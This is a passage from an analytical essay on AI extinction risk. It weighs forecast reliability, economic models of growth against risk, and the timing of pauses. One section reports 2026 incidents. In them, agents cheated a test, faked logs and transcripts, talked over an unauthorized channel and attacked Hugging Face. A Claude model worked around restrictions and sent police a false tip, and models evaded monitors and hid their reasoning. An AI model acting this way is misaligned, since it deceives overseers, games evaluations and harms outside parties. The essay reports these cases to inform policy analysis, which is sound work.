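Chance has a much larger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so chance shifts the average of N scores by roughly √(0.1 ÷ N). That shift falls to 0.00000033 only when N is about 900 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor also get on the order of a trillion forecasts, or a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

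Their conclusion that nobody could detect G's habit goes too far, because it holds only when rare events are mixed with common ones. Suppose someone collected 1,000 unrelated events, each with a true probability of one in a million, to which G had given 1 percent each. If G were right, about ten of them should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Almost certainly none would happen, showing that G's estimates were too high. But forecasters rarely answer that many questions about very unlikely events, and even a perfect record on dam failures and bank collapses would not make someone an expert on superintelligence.

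Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because anyone who gives 0 percent to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Published estimates may also influence later ones. When Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI models, their median answer was 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than researchers gave. This agreement adds little evidence, since the models were trained on human writing that probably included expert polls.

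According to the essay, governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible, and should refuse to restrict AI development on the basis of estimates of that risk, partly because a liberal state owes people a justification for limiting their freedom.

### Replies to the argument

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that people can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities, each based on experience. These are the probabilities that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that this AI is misaligned, and that it causes the extinction of the less capable species. To estimate the chance of building such AI, people can look at how often machines have already surpassed them at particular tasks. For misalignment, there are many examples of AI systems, companies and employees pursuing something other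 than what the people in charge wanted. For extinction, Tokson points to what humans have done to other animals, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

Breaking the risk into steps helps show where people disagree but doesn't settle the disagreement. One person might choose 80, 30 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.8 percent, while another might choose 50, 10 and 2 percent, which multiply to 0.1 percent. They disagree most about the last step, where the evidence is also weakest. Humans have driven many species to extinction but spared many more, and none of those species designed humans or could switch them off. Tokson overstates the 2023 survey by writing that a majority of AI experts gave a probability of 10 percent or more. The share was between 37.8 and 51.4 percent, depending on the question.

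A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a simpler objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or in the essay's claim that restricting AI would raise it. Uncertainty about a probability can even be a reason to use a higher number. Someone who thinks a perfectly informed expert would be equally likely to say 0.01 percent or 5 percent should act as if the risk were about 2.5 percent, which is half the high figure but 250 times the low one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That may be right, but it concerns what governments owe their citizens and is not evidence that the risk is small.

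A government only needs to know whether the risk of extinction is high enough to justify a particular rule, not its exact probability. If a compulsory test is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, then the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent both support it, and the government needn't decide who is right. It would have to decide if it were considering a long pause that is worth its cost only above 2 percent. Cheap and effective rules are worthwhile even when the risk is low, so the unreliability of the estimates is a much better objection to a ban than to a test.

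This eases the problem but doesn't solve it, because a skeptic can doubt even the 0.1 percent. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates near zero. People also disagree about what counts as a high probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her estimate of doom was only 15 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security experts in which a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI. The experts didn't need to agree on a probability to make that comparison, but they were judging catastrophe in general, not extinction.

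The estimates make it unreasonable to claim confidently that the risk is zero, but they are too poor to use for choosing between a policy that makes sense at a 1 percent risk and one that makes sense only at 5 percent.

The estimates also don't quite measure p in the inequality (p − q) × L > B, which is the risk if the government does not impose the limit. Most respondents gave their overall expectation, which includes a guess about what governments will do. Someone who expects strict rules in time might answer 1 percent, but 10 percent if told to assume no rules. Another commenter on the essay compared this to an asteroid that everyone is sure engineers would deflect. The chance of an impact is nearly zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection.

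The difference between the 2026 panel's two scenarios, 10 percent and 2 percent, also does not show how much a slowdown would help. AI might progress slowly because the technical problems turn out to be hard, which would slow everyone, whereas a law might slow only the companies that obey it.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

The forecasts in the table were all made before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hubinger, however, gave his figure two months after the attack. In August, two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

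OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title. They also tried to tamper with the logs, and 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined were fake. They seem to have carried out the attack to learn how the scoring worked. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might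 be the last one people get.

Anthropic had smaller incidents of its own. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, which Fortune reported that month, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam, and Anthropic found and reported the incident two months later. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations.

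The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked at whether people would notice such behavior. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning reveals. Recent models also evaded a monitor more often when testers told them to break out of weak simulated enclosures and the monitor could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet.

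These findings are strong evidence about misalignment and oversight, the middle part of Tokson's chain. In 2024 he had to rely on examples such as a program that deleted the data it was supposed to sort. Two years later, hundreds of agents cooperated for days toward a goal their developer did not want, and some of the records were false. People stopped them, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel concluded in September that this offers no assurance about more capable systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

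Even the evidence on loss of control is limited. The July agents acted to score well on a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power or tried to avoid being switched off. In the British experiments, the testers told the models to escape, so the results show the models' capabilities but not whether they would try to escape without being told to. Better isolation would probably have prevented some of the incidents.

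How far an incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if AI is heading for disaster than if it isn't. Nobody knows that ratio for the July attack. If the attack was three times as likely in the first case, a 5 percent estimate should rise to about 14 percent, and a 0.38 percent estimate to about 1.1 percent. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of about twelve.

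The incidents provide almost no evidence about the last step, from loss of control to human extinction. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that much of the relevant evidence lies outside AI research. Whether an engineered virus could kill all of humanity is a question for biologists. AI systems' ability to dominate people who were trying to stop them depends partly on how easily those people could cut off the systems' electricity and spare parts. Benthall, who supports regulating AI, thinks governments that fear a virus should spend more on public health, regardless of whether a person or an AI might design it.

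## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

A government that knew the exact probability of extinction would still have to decide whether AI's benefits were worth the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), uses the value of a statistical life to weigh the economic growth AI could bring against its danger in two simple models. In both, an imaginary planner chooses for everyone, aiming to maximize total well-being. The results bear on premise 3 because they give the level of risk above which people would be better off forgoing the benefits.

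### When to switch AI off

In the first model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, and in each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. The planner runs it for T years and then switches it off. Survivors keep the consumption they have reached, with no further growth. Starting from consumption of c₀,

consumption after T years = c₀ × e^(gT)

probability of surviving T years = e^(−δT)

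To weigh faster growth against extinction risk, the planner needs a value for life. Jones spreads the usual $10 million value of a life over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which comes to $250,000 a year. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. Jones calls this multiple v.

One more year of AI raises consumption in every later year by g. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v times a year's consumption. The extra year is worth having if δ × v is less than g, so the planner should stop when

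v = g ÷ δ

Population size and the discount rate affect both sides of the comparison equally, so they cancel out. People now value a year of life at six years' consumption. If AI produces growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction hazard of 1 percent, g ÷ δ is 10, and the planner should run AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. At a hazard of 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below six, so the planner should never switch AI on. With 10 percent growth, the planner should use AI only if the hazard is below 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

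How long it takes v to rise from six to ten depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma), the curvature of the utility function, which relates well-being u to consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. Jones chooses ū so that v equals 6 today.

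If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 1, then v = 6 + log c. For v to reach 10, log c has to rise to 4, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher. The planner then runs AI for 4.5 years and accepts a risk of about 4 percent. If γ is 3, the planner runs AI for 2.4 years and accepts a risk of 2 percent.

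The planner gains little by taking a one-in-three risk of extinction. Survivors' well-being rises from 6 to 10, but there is only a 67 percent chance that anyone survives, so expected well-being rises from 6 to 6.7. With γ at 2, expected well-being rises to less than 6.1. A gamble with so little expected gain is a poor basis for policy when nobody knows δ to within a factor of two.

### Why even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk

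When γ is 2, the utility function is u = 7 − 1/c. An average American already has a utility of 6, and no amount of money could raise anyone's above 7. Extra wealth could therefore add at most one unit of well-being a year for that person, while death would take away six. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit.

Jones's second model shows how much this matters. Here the whole risk comes at once, when people first introduce AI. If they survive, AI raises growth for good. Without AI, consumption grows 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts future well-being at 1 percent a year and loses another 1 percent to mortality, for a total of 2 percent. With γ at 2, the value of the future is

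without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI and 10 percent growth: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 342

The planner should accept the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 percent. If AI made consumption infinite overnight, the second term would be zero and the value would be 350, which would raise the cutoff to only 7.1 percent.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
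|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that such a low γ describes what people want. Most estimates of γ from people's behavior are also above 1.

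Permanent growth of 10 percent is far more than most economists expect. The middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable is 4.5 percent. With γ at 2, permanent growth at that rate lowers the cutoff from 4.9 to 2.9 percent, and growth of 3 percent lowers it to 1.5 percent. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, so on these assumptions that expert should take the gamble for 10 percent growth but not for 4.5 percent. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent should take it in all three cases.

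### Why longer lives change the answer

The right-hand columns of the table show the cutoffs if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra money makes each year of life slightly better, and less so the richer people are. Extra years don't lose value like this, because a rich person's 150th year is worth as much as the 50th, apart from discounting. Jones describes longer lives and extinction as "in the same units".

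Most of the 29 percent comes from longer life rather than faster growth. A person who discounts the future at 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying can expect 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, discounted years of life. Halving the chance of dying raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Someone who cared only about living longer would accept a 25 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for that gain, even if AI did not raise incomes at all.

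A doubled life expectancy is a very large benefit, though, and Jones chose it as an illustration. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be just under 10 percent. That is still twice the figure for growth alone, so medical progress is probably a better reason to take risks with AI than greater wealth.

A planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but much more if it does. In the case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones lowered the discount rate until the future counted almost fully. Without any medical benefit, the cutoff fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With mortality halved, it rose from 30 to 91 percent. Birth rates stay the same in this model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the well-being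 of all the additional people.

That second result depends on a disputed view about population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger harsimony, assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if well-being rises in proportion to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent if it rises even more slowly. Someone who sees no value in creating extra people has little reason to accept the 91 percent figure.

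### What the cutoffs imply for limits

Jones's second model compares AI now with no AI ever. The cutoff is the value of p at which a permanent ban that removes the whole risk would break even in the inequality (p − q) × L > B. A temporary limit can be worthwhile with a much smaller reduction in risk, because people still get most of the benefits. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces a 5 percent risk to 4.9 percent. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay has to reduce the risk to about 4.4 percent, because some people who would die during that year might otherwise have lived much longer.

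So a person can think developing AI is worth the extinction risk and still favor waiting a year first. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and expects AI to double life expectancy should oppose a permanent ban, since 5 percent is far below 29 percent, but should support a one-year delay if it would remove an eighth of the risk.

### The value of a year of life

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious result with a similar model. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent and AI raises annual growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. Their planner would build AI only if the risk of immediate extinction were below 0.28 percent. With γ at 1, the cutoff would be 45 percent.

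The 0.28 percent cutoff depends heavily on an assumption about the value of life. Jones chose ū to match the value people put on their own lives, but Growiec and Prettner use a utility function without such an adjustment. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. If annual consumption is $40,000, a year of life would be worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Replacing the 430 with Jones's value of six in their main case raises the cutoff from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

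The paper is more useful on when extinction might happen. An AI system could serve people well for decades and then kill them, perhaps because its developers gave it goals that seemed right at the time but that nobody could correct later. Growiec and Prettner calculate that their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. With Jones's value of life, 63 years would be enough. Few people would agree to a plan certain to kill everyone in 63 years. The planner would because, at a discount rate of 3 percent, everything after that date makes up only 15 percent of the value of a future with constant well-being. A discount rate that suits ordinary investments can therefore give strange answers about extinction.

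Growiec and Prettner also find that, with γ at 1 and a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would pay 87.5 percent of consumption every year to make AI safe. This sacrifice is smaller than it seems, because in an economy growing 30 percent a year, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what people should spend today and gets much smaller figures, though still at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most cases.

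### Who takes the gamble

The extinction risk a person would accept depends on how much they consume. Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption is for an average American. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption, and someone who consumes $80,000 values it at 13. For 10 percent growth, the first person should accept an extinction risk of up to 4 percent a year, and the second no more than about 0.8 percent.

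At a hazard of 1 percent, each of them would want to stop AI once their own consumption reached about $63,000 a year. The poorer person would reach that level after about 11 years and the average American after 4.5, while the richer person is already past it and so would never start. If γ is 1, they disagree much less, and the highest acceptable hazards are 1.9 and 1.5 percent. In SIEPR's account of the work, Jones suggests that people in poor countries might be more willing than Americans to risk AI running amok, because an extra thousand dollars would do more for them.

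This reasoning assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If most of the gains go to shareholders in a few rich countries, a farm worker in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction as they do but gains much less. Someone who would get neither higher consumption nor a longer life from AI has no selfish reason to accept any risk. Growth could still justify the risk for people in general, but only if governments shared the proceeds widely or the winners' gains mattered more than the losers' chance of death.

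Jones points out that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to accept the risk of extinction, and think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to such risk. They may also feel that their rivals leave them no choice. A founder who stands to become enormously rich and famous could rationally accept a gamble that most of the other people it might kill would refuse.

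### Whether extinction is worse than the same number of deaths

Suppose one disaster is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity, and another has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, and Jones's planner treats the two disasters as equally bad. Jones acknowledges that many people instinctively see the second as worse, and that following this instinct could lower the cutoffs.

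*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains why someone might see a difference between dying alone and dying in human extinction. A completely selfish person has no reason to care whether everyone else dies too, so they discount the future by the yearly chance of dying alone, m, plus the yearly chance of human extinction, M. A parent who cares about the family can take comfort in children and grandchildren who will live on. If births replace deaths, the family discounts the future only by M, because it can outlast the deaths of individual members but not extinction.

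The difference could easily change the answer in Jones's first model. Counting extinction as twice as bad as Jones does has the same effect at the start as doubling the hazard, δ. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner would then never switch AI on, even with γ at 1.

Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they gain by removing any one danger, and the more sense it makes to enjoy themselves now. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, humanity can expect about 100 more years, but at 0.1 percent it can expect about 1,000. Preventing a separate, one-time 1 percent chance of extinction saves one expected year in the first case and ten in the second. This is a reason to tackle large and lasting risks together, since removing most of the yearly risk would make every other precaution more valuable.

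### What people could gain by waiting

Jones's first model has no growth when AI is off. This makes AI look better than it is, because Western economies have long grown at about 2 percent a year without it. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this ordinary growth. With a 1 percent hazard, 10 percent growth from AI and γ just above 1, the optimal length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs it. Ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI produces 30 percent growth.

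Jones also leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to delay AI until people can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with 30 percent growth once AI is running. The pause helped only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell by the larger amount. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent. A planner with a higher γ runs AI for only a few years, so the pause has little risk to reduce.

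Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers the yearly hazard from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. In the original results, not pausing was best in many cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had compared only nearby options and missed better ones further away. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some of those cases, so the original table is not good evidence against long pauses.

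In Houlden's model, the hazard falls simply because time passes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the work needed to reduce it. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control. That probability is a subjective estimate, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

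The safer policy is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety and customers. If safety research is just productive enough for a year's delay to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a set ceiling, this policy reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all of it from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, the company can keep to the ceiling after only 7.5 months of safety work, and customers lose about 4 percent.

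All of this model's results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. By the end, researchers would have to cut the hazard to about one fifty-seventh of its unprotected level. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17 months even if all the company's computers worked on safety. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 30 months, the most the deadline allows for everything. Gan also mentions a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one.

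### Whether faster growth could make people safer

Jones assumes that stopping AI stops the danger. But some dangerous technologies already exist, and people might be safer if they quickly developed better defenses. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the yearly risk of disaster depend on the level of technology. If each of ten stages of development lasts ten years and carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total risk is 10 percent. If each stage lasts five years, the total is 5 percent. Stopping at any stage would make disaster certain eventually, because the yearly risk would continue forever.

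Greater wealth could also lower the risk. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible planner spends a larger share of income on safety. In this model, the hazard rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as people pay to control them. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people never become willing to give up enough consumption. In one example with a current hazard of 0.1 percent a year, leaping ten years ahead in technology raises the probability of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

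This result applies to danger that lasts as long as people live with a technology, which Gan calls state hazard. An example is a deployed AI model that could do harm on any given day. Step hazard comes from building something new, such as a stronger model whose behavior nobody can predict. If ten experiments each have a 1 percent chance of ending the world, doing them in five years is no safer than doing them in ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on step hazard, and they place Jones's model of AI in this category. Changing the pace alone would not reduce step hazard, but a ban would, by preventing the most dangerous experiments.

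In the model, faster growth also speeds up every technology together, including defenses, but a race to build AI may speed up the dangers more than the defenses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. Speeding up technology can then turn a good chance of survival into certain disaster. Applying their argument to AI therefore requires showing that alignment research would advance as fast as AI systems do. If researchers need a fixed number of years to understand these systems, slower development is safer.

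Critics of earlier versions of the work doubted that wealth would make people safer. In a forum summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that risk comes from consumption in Aschenbrenner's original model, whereas technology causes the most worrying risks. The 2024 version answers this by making the hazard depend on technology. Carl Shulman, in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raises the harder objection that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The model's planner governs the whole world and has no such fear, so the model probably overstates how much safer wealth would make a world of rival states.

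Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". This is a strong argument against halting all technological progress but a weaker one against slowing AI, since a country could hold back frontier models while still developing vaccines, cleaner energy and better computer security.

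## The argument that delay also costs lives

If advanced AI could cure diseases that nothing else can, a limit that delays it would lead to deaths that the AI could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse aging. He concludes that people alive today would live longer on average if someone built it fairly soon, even at a considerable risk of killing everyone.

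Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. Bostrom instead compares AI development to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient will live many more years in better health. The patient might sensibly wait for a more skillful surgeon, but not for too long.

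The argument rests on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever choice is made. Bostrom narrows this to people alive today. An impersonal view would also count people who will exist only if humanity survives.

### When launching raises life expectancy

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that level, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everyone this longer life. Launching raises life expectancy if

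(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97 percent, a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years still averages out at 42 years, slightly more than 40.

Bostrom's calculation shows only that the average lifespan would rise even with a 97 percent risk, and he has told critics that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable on that basis. He writes that even his more elaborate models don't support any particular policy by themselves. They do support the weaker claim that a risk of extinction isn't enough to rule out superintelligence for someone who cares only about people alive today, because those people will die anyway.

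### How long to wait

People can delay launching superintelligence instead of launching it today or never. In Bostrom's timing model, researchers make it safer during the delay, but each person has a 2.5 percent (1 in 40) chance of dying in each year of waiting.

If the risk today is 20 percent, launching now gives a life expectancy of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. If people wait a year, 97.5 percent of them live to see the launch, and they get about one more year of ordinary life first. Waiting is better if the risk has by then fallen to some level y such that

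0.975 × (1 − y) × 1,400 + 1 > 1,120

y < 18%

A year of safety research therefore has to remove about a tenth of the risk, or about half if the risk starts at 5 percent. If it starts at 1 percent, a year's wait can't be worthwhile, because 2.5 percent of people would die during the wait and even a perfectly safe launch would remove only a 1 percent risk.

The figure of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8 percent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 19.5 percent. The model assumes a constant death rate, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so it also understates how many of them would die during a very long wait.

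The best waiting time t in the model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, a delay would lose more lives than it saves, so the best time to launch is now. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it falls by 99 percent a year, the best wait is only nine and a half months, because by then research has removed almost all of the risk.

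### What discounting changes

These results value a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year of life today, but many people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 years, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97 percent to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 percent.

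The table shows some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at this discount rate, for different risks of launching today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 93 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 17 years |
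| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. If that were the risk of launching today and it fell by 10 percent a year, people should wait 11 years, when the risk would be 15 percent. If it fell by 50 percent a year, they should wait four years. Irving's estimate probably already allows for some safety progress, so the risk of launching today could be higher. As in Gan's model, the answer depends on a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured, so a government can't use the table to decide how long to wait.

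Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the same change shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life.

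### Why a pause might help most near the end

The pace of safety research probably changes over time. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will apply to it. Once a developer has a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months after that, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress later, when researchers have solved the easier problems.

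If safety research is most productive just before launch, a pause then improves safety much more than an equally long pause today. In many scenarios in Bostrom's model, the best late pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, people should also speed up the earlier stages so that researchers reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

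He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. With such tests, people do better to let the results decide the launch date than to fix it in advance, because they can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests in the model are crude, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes each one 80 percent of the time. They help only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when a system fails.

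The case for a late pause is plausible, and Amodei gave a similar reason for not slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much. But Bostrom's model assumes that AI can't kill everyone until someone deliberately launches it. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test in July 2026, before anyone had decided to release them. If a much more capable system could do the same, months of testing would be dangerous, and people would need to make more progress on safety before building it. It is also hard to know when the late stage has begun. Today's models already help build their successors, so a pause now might be less premature than "swift to harbor" suggests.

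### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. If the rules exempt national security, the work may move to the military, where fewer outsiders can check it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may make a sudden leap when it ends, without society having had a chance to get used to the systems in between.

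A poorly enforced pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret programs. Preventing this would need strong enforcement around the world, which could lead to a totalitarian system or make the pause permanent. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Leaders who are neither old nor sick may also prefer to wait for decades, and so may their successors.

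He thinks a pause is least likely to backfire when the leading company uses its head start to take extra precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the leader is only a few months ahead, so such a pause would be short. The United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

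These dangers are reasons to doubt premise 2, that a limit would lower the risk. Bostrom calls them plausible but gives no probabilities, so his list can't show that a typical pause would do more harm than good. Some also depend on how a government writes the rule, which can leave out a military exemption, for instance, or include an end date.

### Who should want to wait

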